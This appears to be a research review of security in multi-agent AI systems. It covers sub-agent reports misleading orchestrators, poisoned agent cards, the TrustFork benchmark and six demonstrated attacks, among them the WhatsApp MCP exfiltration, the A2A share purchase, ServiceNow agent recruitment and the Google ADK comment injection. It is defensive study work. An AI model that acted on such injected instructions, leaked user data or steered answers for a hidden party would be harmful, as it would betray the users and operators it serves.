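Delegation did little harm when the sub-agent was as capable as the orchestrator. With a weaker sub-agent, much of the harm seems to come from what its report left out. In the five-document test, Opus 5 noticed the forgery's missing origin in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, while Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96. The final answer was wrong in 21 of the 96 runs where the report mentioned it (22%) and in 54 of the 84 where it didn't (64%). Wang and Mannby did not control what the reports included. The omission also can't be the whole explanation, because it didn't predict errors in the test with the false expert note.

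In a separate simulation, five models had to incorporate a worker's report into an answer. When the worker had been fooled, the models repeated its error in 751 of 757 trials. When they also received the original source, they made no errors in 780 trials. The models could recognise the right answer but could not get it from the report alone. This is a reason to let the travel assistant's orchestrator see the hotel listings as well as the hotel agent's summary.

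The choice of forgery partly limits these results. When Wang and Mannby removed the two warning signs from another type of forgery, the orchestrators gave the wrong answer at least 175 times out of 180, even when they read the files themselves. Codex was also wrong 99 times out of 180 on the five forged documents without any delegation. Both products, however, resisted explicit injected instructions. Recent models may therefore be better at rejecting commands than at detecting plausible false records, and a component has little need for commands to influence the answer.

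Outsiders can influence answers in the same way through public web pages. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested agents that search the web and write long reports. Adding a short text to one frequently retrieved page could get the attacker's content cited in 38% to 51% of the reports on a topic. Excluding pages written by the public stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

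False data can leave a user worse off than having no tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, scored GPT-4o's answers by their overlap with the correct ones. The model scored 65.8 out of 100 with accurate search results, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with persistently misleading ones. In a test on a smaller model, accurate results that arrived after a misleading one repaired most of the damage. So a second, accurate hotel source could help even if the orchestrator consults it late.

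When the component itself is malicious, the operator may need several components to do the same job. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) includes agents from untrusted third parties in its threat model. With existing methods of combining agents' replies, malicious replies changed the result in up to 100% of tests. The paper's proposed method selects the reply closest in meaning to a large enough group of the others, and it withstood every attack tested. It depends on most of the agents being honest, and a travel assistant with a single hotel agent has no other replies to compare. Three booking firms that earn commission from the same hotels could also agree on a bad recommendation.

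### Restricting the paths a system may take

One way to stop false reports from causing harmful actions is to have another model check whether each action serves the user's goal. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha et al., 2025) found that such checks missed some attacks. The paper proposed ControlValve, which sets the permitted execution paths before the system reads any untrusted text. ControlValve is based on control-flow integrity, a security principle that restricts a program to paths set in advance.

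*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how ControlValve works. At the planning stage, a model draws a graph of the calls agents may make and writes a rule in ordinary language for each connection. While the system runs, a fixed program first checks that each call follows the graph. Another model then judges whether the call's content and context obey the rule.

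In the travel assistant, the graph might let the orchestrator call the flight search and the hotel agent, then the payment agent once the customer has agreed to a price. If a false error suggested running a program, the fixed check would block the call, however convincing the error was, because the graph would have no connection to an agent that could run programs. A false report that the customer had agreed to a price would be harder to catch, because the graph would include the call to the payment agent. Blocking that call would depend on the model applying the rule.

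*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that the planning model may write rules that are too loose, which would leave a gap for the rest of the task. Rules that are too strict also cause problems. If the hotel search really does time out and the graph includes no alternative, the assistant has to stop or make a new plan. Developers would lose some of the adaptability that led them to use an orchestrator.

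The checks also take time. Looking up a call in a graph is quick, but asking a model to judge every call delays each action. Paul and Nandy avoided this delay by running their monitor on a similar graph while the agents kept working. Their defences added 225 milliseconds, all from signing and filtering 15 messages at 15 milliseconds each. However, a monitor that runs alongside the agents may raise the alarm only after the agents have sent an email or made a payment.

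*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing the controls outside the agents. Each agent's messages and requests would pass through a separate program that can allow them, remove parts of them, block them or ask the user. An agent misled by a false report could not switch this program off. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved address but not from sending too much information to an approved one, so their design also needs checks that consider context.

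A false report can still mislead the customer even if the system stays on the permitted paths. If the hotel agent falsely reports that nothing is available under €130, the orchestrator may reasonably ask the customer to raise their budget. A sensible graph would allow that question, and a customer who agreed would authorise the higher payment.

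## Does knowing who built a component help?

Knowing who built a component helps an operator limit its access, trace its actions and block it. It helps much less in judging whether a particular reply is true or complete, and a trusted name can mislead the orchestrator. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that orchestrators relied more on a risky sub-agent when the displayed identities were false. Proving that the identities were genuine did not fix this, and the final outcomes were slightly more harmful on average.

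### Three grounds for trusting an outside agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three grounds for trusting an agent. An organisation has direct knowledge of an agent that it governs itself. It can trust a partner's agent because both parties are bound by a shared framework, such as a contract or the rules of a marketplace that vouches for its members. It can judge an unknown agent on the open internet only by the agent's past behaviour, unless a public system can verify the agent's claims.

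The travel company has direct knowledge of its flight-search tool, while its trust in the payment agent depends mostly on its agreement with the bank. If the orchestrator found a new hotel agent in a public directory, the only evidence about that agent might be a record of earlier bookings.

Direct knowledge goes out of date, for example when the bank replaces the model that the travel company tested. How far a marketplace's assurance can be trusted depends on what the marketplace checks. One marketplace might confirm that the booking firm is a registered company, while another might test whether the firm's agent returns every matching hotel. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations in a shared framework test their agents together, because none of them can see enough of the others' agents to simulate them accurately.

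Past behaviour is the weakest ground for trusting an agent because the agent's owner can manipulate it. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that deals fairly until the stakes are high and then cheats. An owner can also register many agents and have them praise one another (a Sybil attack). On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. That is roughly 88 agents per person, so a hundred good reviews there might all come from one or two people.

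Even an accurate record may not show the problem. Suppose the hotel agent has handled 10,000 bookings, all at the right price and confirmed by the hotel. It could have left out the low-commission hotels every time and still have a spotless record, because nobody recorded the omissions.

### What a signed agent card proves

The A2A standard lets a publisher digitally sign its agent card. The caller checks the signature with the publisher's public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the matching private key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out in *We Have All the Cards* that signing is optional and that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims or text meant to sway the orchestrator.

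Signatures are a partial defence against spoofing, in which an attacker publishes a forged card at a malicious web address. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) warns that a spoofed card can let the attacker take over tasks, steal data or impersonate another agent. Signatures don't always prevent this because an attacker could register an address that resembles the booking firm's and sign the forged card with their own key, producing a valid signature. To detect the fraud, the orchestrator's harness would need a record of which key belongs to the real firm.

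Someone therefore has to link keys to firms. Services such as Let's Encrypt do a similar job for secure websites by issuing free certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues report that agents have no widely trusted equivalent, although the technical standards for one exist.

An attacker might instead break into the booking firm's real website and replace its card. A signature would expose the change if the firm kept its private key somewhere else and the caller refused unsigned cards. If the caller accepted unsigned cards, the attacker could leave the signature off.

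Li, Chu and colleagues tested attacks of this kind in A2ASecBench, a benchmark presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, two of its six attack types use agent cards. These are spoofing and "capability cloaking", which misrepresents an agent's abilities. Mao and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that spoofed cards can redirect an orchestrator's choice of agent. The benchmark tests whether systems withstand the attacks but doesn't include a way to check a card before the orchestrator reads it.

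### Checking what the card claims

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people classified the cards from their text alone and agreed that 282 were benign, 27 were suspicious and one was malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency-analysis agent and included, in the middle of ordinary marketing copy, an instruction for other agents to recommend it first. The company behind the agent probably published the card itself and could have signed it too, so requiring a signature would not have stopped it.

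Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also built a checker called SecCard. It uses fixed rules to look for signs such as disguised characters, and a separate language model to judge the card's meaning. To test the language model's part, they altered each of 60 benign cards in ten ways. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals.

The same model was less precise on the cards from the survey. It caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones but also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false alarms. Detection rates also varied widely between models, from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models tested on a separate set of 260 invented cards.

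A checker like this can find boasts, hidden instructions and skills that don't fit an agent's stated purpose, but it can't establish whether a plausible claim is true. The hotel agent's card could include the claim that it searches every hotel in Lisbon, even if it searches only those that pay commission. The travel company would have to test the agent to find out.

### Models' preferences among sources

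A genuine name can also affect how a model treats information. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to choose the better of two items with equivalent content but different sources. Many consistently favoured certain news outlets, journals or shops. Larger models usually had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly.

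Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names between articles changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened their preferences.

Some of these preferences were reasonable. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about medicine but only 19% when they were about computer vision. Others depended on how the name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons that used its name but 53% of those that used its handle on the social network X. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such weaknesses by imitating a trusted name.

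Information with any named source may have an advantage. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), which used invented sources, all the models tested preferred information with a source to information without one. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports that web-search agents also favour some sources over others when the content is the same. The travel assistant might therefore favour the booking firm's hotels just because the firm's name appears beside them.

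An operator may get better results by telling the model what to look for than what to ignore. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano choose among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time. This rose to 70% when they told it to prioritise price. So "find the cheapest quiet hotel" is probably a more useful instruction for the orchestrator than "ignore the booking firm's reputation". Even so, such instructions were far from reliable in the models they tested, which were mostly small and dated from 2024 and 2025.

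### One risky sub-agent and three loyal ones

Khan and colleagues measured which item a model chose, while Mao and colleagues studied what happens when the orchestrator also decides who does the work. In their benchmark, TrustFork, an orchestrator has four sub-agents. Three serve the user, and the fourth has a private, risky goal (to ignore danger, carry out an attack hidden in the task's materials or seek more control). The orchestrator can't inspect or change files itself, so it has to delegate both the work and the checking.

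The benchmark has 30 scenarios, including web pages with injected instructions and installed skills that contain harmful code. Each scenario has 63 tasks, which combine:

- seven displays of identity: one that hides identities, plus a true and a false version of each sub-agent's model name, its tier (top-end or cheaper) and whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family;
- three risky goals;
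- three rules on consultation: the orchestrator must consult exactly two sub-agents, all four, or as many as it likes.

This gives 30 × 7 × 3 × 3 = 1,890 tasks. Mao and colleagues ran them on 16 systems, which paired eight orchestrator models with one or more of three harnesses: OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi. Of the 30,240 runs they attempted, 27,826 were valid, meaning the orchestrator had consulted the required number of sub-agents.

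Their main measure of failure is the captured-authority rate. It covers only runs in which another sub-agent's evidence contradicted the risky sub-agent's recommendation:

captured-authority rate = contradicted runs in which the risky sub-agent kept its authority ÷ all contradicted runs.

The risky sub-agent keeps its authority if the orchestrator adopts its recommendation or lets it govern the work. The rate at which this happened averaged 72.0% across the 16 systems and ranged from 48.0% to 100%.

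The 72% is a share of only the runs in which the risky sub-agent was contradicted, and in many runs nobody contradicted it. Mao and colleagues don't report how many contradicted runs each system had, so the 100% for Kimi K2.6 could come from a small number. They list 760 runs in which authority persisted after a contradiction, or 2.7% of the valid runs, but don't say whether these are exactly the runs counted in the rate.

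A high captured-authority rate didn't always lead to a bad outcome, either. Among the systems that used OpenCode, those with Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 as orchestrators had the highest rates and the lowest final-harm scores. The rate is better evidence of how an orchestrator handles disagreement than of how much damage it causes.

When one sub-agent recommended a dangerous action, the orchestrators had a safer response available in 84.0% of tasks, but it determined the outcome in only 25.0%. Wang and Mannby found a different failure, in which a weak sub-agent's report often left out the warning signs.

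In tasks with at least one unsafe response, orchestrators adopted unsafe advice 63.8% of the time when they could consult as many sub-agents as they liked, and 33.5% when they had to consult all four. But the share of tasks in which the risk spread fell by only about five percentage points. Timing seems to have mattered more. When all four had replied and contradicting evidence had arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. In the travel assistant, a second opinion on the hotel would need to arrive before the payment agent charges the card.

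### What changing the labels did

Orchestrators obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that orchestrators favour sub-agents that appear to belong to their own family.

The effect may be this large partly because of how the labels are reversed. In a group of mixed models, one of the four sub-agents belongs to the orchestrator's family, so reversing every label makes the other three appear to belong to it. If an orchestrator consulted only the sub-agents labelled as family, and each of the four was equally likely to have the risky goal, it would get the risky response 25% of the time with true labels and 75% with reversed ones, very close to the published figures. The orchestrator would still be favouring its own family, but the threefold increase would come from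 three times as many sub-agents having the favoured label.

The effect was also smaller at execution than at earlier stages. Reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which the risky response governed execution from 18.1% to 25.3%. Swapping the names of two models, which doesn't change how many sub-agents carry each name, raised the share of tasks in which the risky sub-agent received work from 64.2% to 79.1%.

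Even these comparisons may not isolate the effect of the label. Mao and colleagues used four different groups of models but assigned only one group to each of the 63 tasks in a scenario, rather than testing all 252 combinations. In all three of the paper's side-by-side examples, the models change along with the label. One compares a mixed group labelled with its true tiers to four copies of Minimax M2.5, a cheaper model, labelled as top-end models. The second group did worse, but the false label may not have been the only reason.

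Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged the runs. On a sample of 96, its verdicts on whether the risky sub-agent had captured authority matched those of human experts 92.7% of the time. It was given the same labels as the orchestrator when judging authority, so they may have influenced it too. Mao and colleagues instructed it not to rely on a model's reputation, but a similar instruction had little effect in Khan and colleagues' news test.

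TrustFork's labels also describe the AI model behind each sub-agent, and in some tasks they name the model's provider, but they don't name an outside firm that built the agent. It is reasonable to guess from the two sets of experiments that an orchestrator would favour a well-known booking firm in the same way, but neither tested this.

### Proving identities and hiding them

Mao and colleagues tried three remedies, all with Minimax M3 as the orchestrator. The first hid the sub-agents' identities by labelling them A to D and removing model names from their replies. The second gave the orchestrator proof of which model each sub-agent was running. The third required a fresh check of the evidence before every action that changed something. The table shows the final harm scores, where lower is better.

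| Harness | No remedy | Identities hidden | Identities proved | Check before each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

These are average severity scores from 0 to 100, not percentages of runs that ended in harm. A run scores 20 if the system stays safe by avoiding the danger, and 0 only if it actively stops the danger from spreading. Most runs could therefore have ended safely even with an average of 24.1.

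Proving identities raised the score in all three harnesses. Mao and colleagues attribute the increase to the proof making a label more persuasive without making the sub-agent safer. The proof covers which model is running, but the risky goal is in that model's private instructions. A verified hotel agent could be running the model the booking firm promised and still have instructions to promote high-commission hotels.

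The evidence against proving identities is fairly weak, though. The increase in OpenClaw was only 0.2 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. In Pi, proving identities improved six of the seven other measures, which cover problems such as missed risks and late checks.

Hiding identities helped more consistently, improving 20 of the 24 results (eight measures in each of three harnesses), but final harm still rose slightly in OpenCode and Pi. Mao and colleagues don't report the captured-authority rate for any of the remedies, so it's unclear whether orchestrators paid more attention to contradicting evidence when names were hidden.

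Requiring a check before each change improved six of the eight measures in OpenCode and Pi but only two in OpenClaw. A check is of limited use if the orchestrator doesn't receive the evidence. OpenClaw returned fewer of the sub-agents' answers, and a safer response was visible in only 20.0% of its tasks.

### Why operators still need identities

Lasting identities are still useful, because an agent without one can cheat and come back under another name. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign a record of what its agents do. The signature wouldn't prove that the record is accurate, but it would commit the organisation to it. If the hotel agent reported that the €110 hotel was full, the travel company could later check that statement against the hotel's records and show that the booking firm had made it. The signed record wouldn't settle who is legally responsible, but responsibility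 would be hard to assign without it.

Operators also need to know an agent's identity to withdraw its access. If an attacker takes over the hotel agent, the travel company has to recognise the agent to block it. Reid and colleagues explain that revoking a credential is difficult without a central authority, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check the credential that it is no longer valid. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but this doesn't suit agents that run for a long time.

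Even within one company, an agent may act on a permission that has since changed. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent is allowed to spend $20,000. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Although the company knew exactly whose agent it was, the system still needed to check the limit again at the moment of purchase.

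Limits on access also depend on identity. To give the hotel agent the customer's dates but withhold their card number, the travel company's harness must identify which agent is making the request. Enforcing these limits through fixed rules in the harness is safer than leaving the decision to the orchestrator, because a name may influence the orchestrator.

The two sides could be reconciled if the harness keeps a record of who built each component and gives the orchestrator only a neutral label. Mao and colleagues' remedy used letters as labels, and the harness recorded which model each letter stood for. With that record, the operator could still trace actions, revoke access and restrict permissions. The remedy may slow the system down. The average time per task rose from 153 to 270 seconds in OpenCode, although it barely changed in OpenClaw.

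Sometimes the orchestrator needs to know something about a message's source. A message that the customer's card has been declined matters because it comes from the bank, which has the power to decline it. The harness could label the bank's agent "payment authority" and the booking firm's agent "hotel search", which would show what each is responsible for without naming a brand. No published experiment appears to have tested such labels. The brand would also be hard to hide if the booking firm's agent mentioned the firm's name in its replies or wrote in a recognizable style.

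Knowing who built what also helps the operator choose a second opinion. In TrustFork, when the contradicting evidence came from a single sub-agent of the orchestrator's own family, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when it came from a single sub-agent of another family. The two groups of tasks differed in other ways too, as the orchestrator had consulted the risky sub-agent first much more often in the same-family group. A separate reason to want variety is that two hotel agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation usually can't see which models its partners use unless their agreement requires them to disclose it. The travel company could make that disclosure a condition of the contract.

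## Has this happened in products people use?

Researchers have found these weaknesses in commercial products and live systems, but the best-known public cases don't include an attack that gave users a false answer. Six accounts published between April 2025 and October 2026 describe agents or tools misdirecting one another. Most concern hidden actions, such as leaking private messages or buying shares. Two involve changes to something a person would read, such as a confirmation box or the comments on a software project.

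### A hostile tool beside a WhatsApp server

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs connected an AI application to two MCP servers. One was legitimate and let the assistant read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other was a hostile server that the researchers had built. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) explains how a tool description on the hostile server got the assistant to send the user's chat history to a stranger over WhatsApp, without the assistant having to call the hostile tool. The model read both servers' descriptions together, so text about one tool could change how the model used another. Isolating the hostile server's code would not have helped, because the attack consisted only of text.

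The user had a chance to stop the attack, because Cursor, the coding application in the test, asked for confirmation before each tool call, as did Anthropic's Claude Desktop. But the user had approved the hostile tool while its description was still harmless, and applications at the time didn't alert users when a description changed. When the assistant was about to send the stolen messages, the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The rest of the message was out of view, and Cursor hid the scrollbar that would have hinted at more text, so a user could have approved the message without seeing most of it.

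Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment that needed no hostile server. An outsider sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the legitimate server returned that message with the user's other chats, the assistant leaked the user's contacts. The researchers found this attack slightly harder and had to adapt their text to its new context. They suggested that models may give tool outputs less weight than tool descriptions, which fits Syed and Yasaei's later results.

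The post doesn't mention a reply from Cursor, Anthropic or WhatsApp. A week earlier, in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Invariant Labs had listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and the automation company Zapier among the providers it considered susceptible to attacks through tool descriptions.

### A research agent and a financial assistant

Unlike a hostile document, a hostile agent can hold a conversation and adapt to the replies. Unit 42 demonstrated this in October 2025 with two agents connected over A2A. A user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant passed the request to a research agent that Unit 42 had made hostile.

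In the first test, the research agent asked a series of follow-up questions before delivering the news. The financial assistant answered them and gradually gave away its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation about their investments. The assistant's log recorded this exchange in 17 entries between the original request and the final reply. In the second test, the research agent got the assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't ordered. That test assumed the attacker already knew which tools the assistant had.

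Unit 42 could see all this because it was using a developer's screen that showed every internal step. In an ordinary chat window, the user would probably have seen only the news summary they asked for. The research agent supplied the material for that summary, so it could also have slanted the news, perhaps to promote a particular share. Unit 42 did not test this.

Unit 42 set up both agents for the demonstration, so no vendor had a product to fix. It found no flaw in the A2A protocol and had not seen the attack used outside the demonstration. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, and chose A2A because the protocol is meant to connect agents from different organisations.

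Unit 42 mainly recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, such as a fixed part of the screen or a phone notification. This would have given the user a chance to refuse the share purchase. Judging by Invariant Labs' experiment, the confirmation would also need to show every detail in full.

### ServiceNow's own agents

Now Assist is the AI product of ServiceNow, which sells software that companies use to manage IT support and other internal work. In November 2025, AppOmni, a company that sells security tools for business software, reported that text written by an outsider could cause one Now Assist agent to bring in another for a harmful task.

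The attack relied on agent discovery, a feature that lets an agent that can't finish a job find one that can. Three default settings made this possible. Both of the language models that customers could choose supported discovery, agents placed in the same chat channel automatically joined one team, and each newly published agent was visible to its teammates. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators didn't know about the background software that matched agents to tasks.

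Aaron Costello, who did the research, used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and categorises support tickets, and the other reads and changes records. Using an account that could not read other people's tickets, Costello created a ticket containing instructions. When an administrator asked the first agent to process this ticket, it brought in the second agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

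This worked because Now Assist agents normally act with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. The agents were therefore confused deputies, using the administrator's access to carry out a stranger's request. In other tests, Costello got agents to give administrator rights to an ordinary account and to email records out of the system.

AppOmni doesn't report what the agent finally told the administrator, so the case is evidence of hidden actions but not of a false answer. The attacker could see the result by opening their own ticket.

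ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified the settings in its documentation. Costello agreed in part, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the problem "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". ServiceNow's position has some merit, because the attack worked only when tools could run without a person's approval, and customers can require approval or put agents in separate teams. But customers first have to know that discovery is on, and ServiceNow had turned it on by default.

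AppOmni also had a commercial interest in the problem. On 19 November, it announced a product to protect Now Assist agents from such attacks (AppOmni, 2025). That calls for caution about how common or serious the problem is, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour itself in its reply.

### Amazon Bedrock with its safeguards off

In a 2026 study of Amazon Bedrock, Unit 42 tested a sample application that AWS provides for training. Its orchestrator ran three sub-agents that forecast energy use, advised on solar panels and helped reduce peak demand. The attacker was a legitimate user typing into the chat window, so no component was hostile or passed on text from an outsider.

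The user got sub-agents to describe their instructions and tools, although Bedrock's standard instructions barred the orchestrator from disclosing them. The user also got the solar agent to file a false support ticket asking for a refund and free credits. The attacks reached sub-agents through the orchestrator and, in routing mode, directly. The system gave answers that its developer had not intended, but the user reading them was the attacker.

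Unit 42 ran these attacks without Bedrock's guardrails or the step that screens the user's input. At AWS's suggestion, Unit 42 then turned on the guardrail for prompt attacks, which stopped all the attacks. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself, and confirmed with Amazon's security team that the two safeguards block the attacks when properly configured.

This is good evidence that a customer who leaves the safeguards off takes an avoidable risk. It is weaker evidence of how well the guardrail would work against a determined attacker, because Unit 42 doesn't report rewriting its attacks to get past the guardrail.

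### Google's agents on a public repository

The case closest to a live attack concerns Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), free software for building agents. Google keeps the code in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss their work. Anyone can report a problem there or propose a change, which a member of the project must approve. Google ran AI agents in the repository to help handle these reports and proposals. Some agents read whatever the public submitted, while others had more power and were supposed to act only when a trusted person asked them to.

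In *I'll Just Call You*, published in August by the security company Pillar Security, Lisichkin (2026) explains how a stranger could get around this restriction. The public agent posted its comments through an account with trusted-collaborator status. Text in a stranger's proposal could lead the agent to post a comment that triggered one of the more powerful agents. The restriction checked who had posted the comment but not where its text had come from, so the agent's comment passed.

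The stranger misled the first agent, and the second received a request from an account that Google had told it to trust. Google had built or configured both agents, and neither was hostile, so it is slightly misleading to say that one agent deceived the other.

Lisichkin tested the attack in a copy of Google's set-up. There, the more powerful agent gave access to a credential with permission to edit other people's comments, submit approvals and dismiss requests for review. Lisichkin used the credential to fake a conversation on the page a maintainer would read. In it, a project member appeared to have asked for an automated check, and the check appeared to have approved a malicious change.

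A few days after the first discovery, Google added two more automated workflows to the repository, and Lisichkin found a similar gap between them. This time, a stranger who reported a problem could run commands on the machine running the agent and take the credentials stored there. Lisichkin could not tell from outside how much access those credentials gave.

Google accepted both reports in June 2026. It made the repository more secure and credited Lisichkin for the first report, but paid no reward because a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change. By 2 July it had removed the workflows described in the second report, and it confirmed a fix on 21 July. Google judged that attack less serious than it looked because code goes through another internal review before reaching the main codebase. *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026),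 an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, also records that Google deleted the workflows and patched the flaws.

Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a real production system. The flaw was in a live system, but Lisichkin did not demonstrate the first attack on one. Before Lisichkin's report, however, another researcher had got Google's live public agent to post a harmless marker of their choosing. Lisichkin also gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts across the repository.

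At the DEF CON security conference, Lisichkin described the effect of such comments as "almost boring" at first glance, because the greater danger was what they could trigger. But the marker is the clearest example in the six cases of an outsider's words reaching the public through a live, trusted agent. If the text had been a false statement about the code, readers would have seen it under the name of an account that Google trusted.

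### Instructions that cross from one protocol to another

*ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, October 2026) reports on work by the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who described chains in which a malicious instruction enters one component and then passes to the next as an ordinary request from a trusted component. For example, an attacker could get in through a tool connected over MCP and reach an agent connected over A2A. Each component would appear to be doing its normal job.

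Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting". *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint posted in May, presents three scenarios. In the first, an attacker moves from a tool to an agent by exploiting the trust between them. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates another to gain access to tools. In the third, text that arrives over one protocol changes what the system does over the other. Only the second requires a malicious component.

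If the travel assistant's flight search used MCP and its payment agent used A2A, an airline's fare note could gain authority as it was passed along, just as the hotel owner's demand for advance payment did.

The product flaws in Antipov's article are more conventional. One was in Google's MCP Toolbox, a tool server that other developers can install. MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the official record of the flaw, credits Mohiuddin with finding it. An attacker could make the server contact addresses it should not, including ones inside a company's private network. Google gave the flaw a severity score of 8 out of 10 and fixed it in version 1.5.0. The other flaw, in a tool server from the security company Rapid7, scored 2.7.

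Web servers had faults of the first kind long before AI agents existed. According to the record, this flaw could be triggered in a new way, because the harmful input can come from text that a model has read. But the flaw does not show that an instruction travelled through a company's agents and changed what a user was told. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 31 July.

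### How the cases compare

The table sorts the six cases by where the researchers demonstrated the problem and whose text or component caused it. The last column describes how the problem would change what people see.

| Case | Where it was demonstrated | Source of the attack | Effect on what people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp server (Invariant Labs) | Real application in a test | A hostile component, then an honest one carrying an outsider's message | Confirmation box hid most of the message |
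| Financial assistant (Unit 42) | Agents set up for the test | Hostile component | None; the news summary arrived as expected |
| Now Assist (AppOmni) | Commercial product in a test | Honest component carrying an outsider's ticket | Not reported |
| Amazon Bedrock (Unit 42) | Sample application, safeguards off | The user | Unintended answers, read only by the attacker |
| Google's ADK repository (Lisichkin) | Flaws in a live system; first attack run in a copy | Honest component carrying an outsider's text | Outsider's text in live comments; false approvals in the copy |
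| Crossing protocols (Mohiuddin) | Attack scenarios, plus flaws in two released products | Hostile or honest component, depending on the scenario | None described |

All six cases are researchers' demonstrations or analyses. Only the Google case includes evidence that other people acted on a live system, and the one successful attempt Lisichkin describes was another researcher's harmless test.

Hostile components exist outside the laboratory. According to the security company CloudSEK, the first confirmed malicious MCP server in the wild dates to September 2025. The server, a package called postmark-mcp, contained a backdoor, which gives an attacker hidden access. CloudSEK doesn't mention any effect on the answers users received.

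The two cases involving a vendor's own working agents, at ServiceNow and Google, did not depend on a third-party builder. An outsider supplied only text, and the vendor's agents acted on it. An operator that distrusted only other companies' components would have missed both problems. None of the six cases concerned a co-developed component, so there is no public example of how two partners would divide the blame or the repairs.

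In two of the six cases, the attacker could control something that other people would read. In the WhatsApp test, text from the hostile server led to a confirmation box that misled the user. In the Google case, outsiders could put their own words into public comments and create false approvals. None of these was a reply to a user's question, and no researcher in the six cases tried to make an assistant give a user a false answer.

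The attackers may still have had the opportunity. Unit 42's research agent supplied the news the user would read. ServiceNow's ticket agent can write summaries, and text that can make it recruit another agent could probably change a summary too. Wang and Mannby's tests on Claude Code and Codex remain better evidence that false data can reach the final answer in a commercial product.

Researchers may have concentrated on hidden actions because these are easier to prove. They can use a log to show that an assistant bought ten shares nobody ordered, but showing that a summary is biased may require a long argument about what a fair one would have included. Reward programmes can reinforce this focus. Google's panel told Lisichkin that it doesn't pay for supply-chain attacks that require social engineering, which means manipulating a person. Under such a rule, an attack that misleads its reader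 can earn less than one that steals a password.

Commercial steering is even less likely to appear in such reports, because it involves no software flaw for a security researcher to find.

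## Is it enough to secure each component separately?

Securing each component separately is not enough, because text that one agent safely handles as data can reach the next agent as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this in October 2026 with agents that each ran CaMeL, one of the strictest published defences against prompt injection. They also designed a joint protocol, multi-CaMeL, which stopped every attack in their tests. However, it protects only the system's choice of actions, so a component can follow the protocol and still return a false or incomplete answer.

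### How CaMeL protects a single agent

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed splitting an assistant between two language models to resist prompt injection. Google DeepMind researchers and their collaborators developed the idea into CaMeL in 2025. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed CaMeL as an exception to years of "alarmingly little progress".

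Suppose a customer asks the travel company's assistant to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon on 4 May and email them the details. With CaMeL, the assistant does this in four steps:

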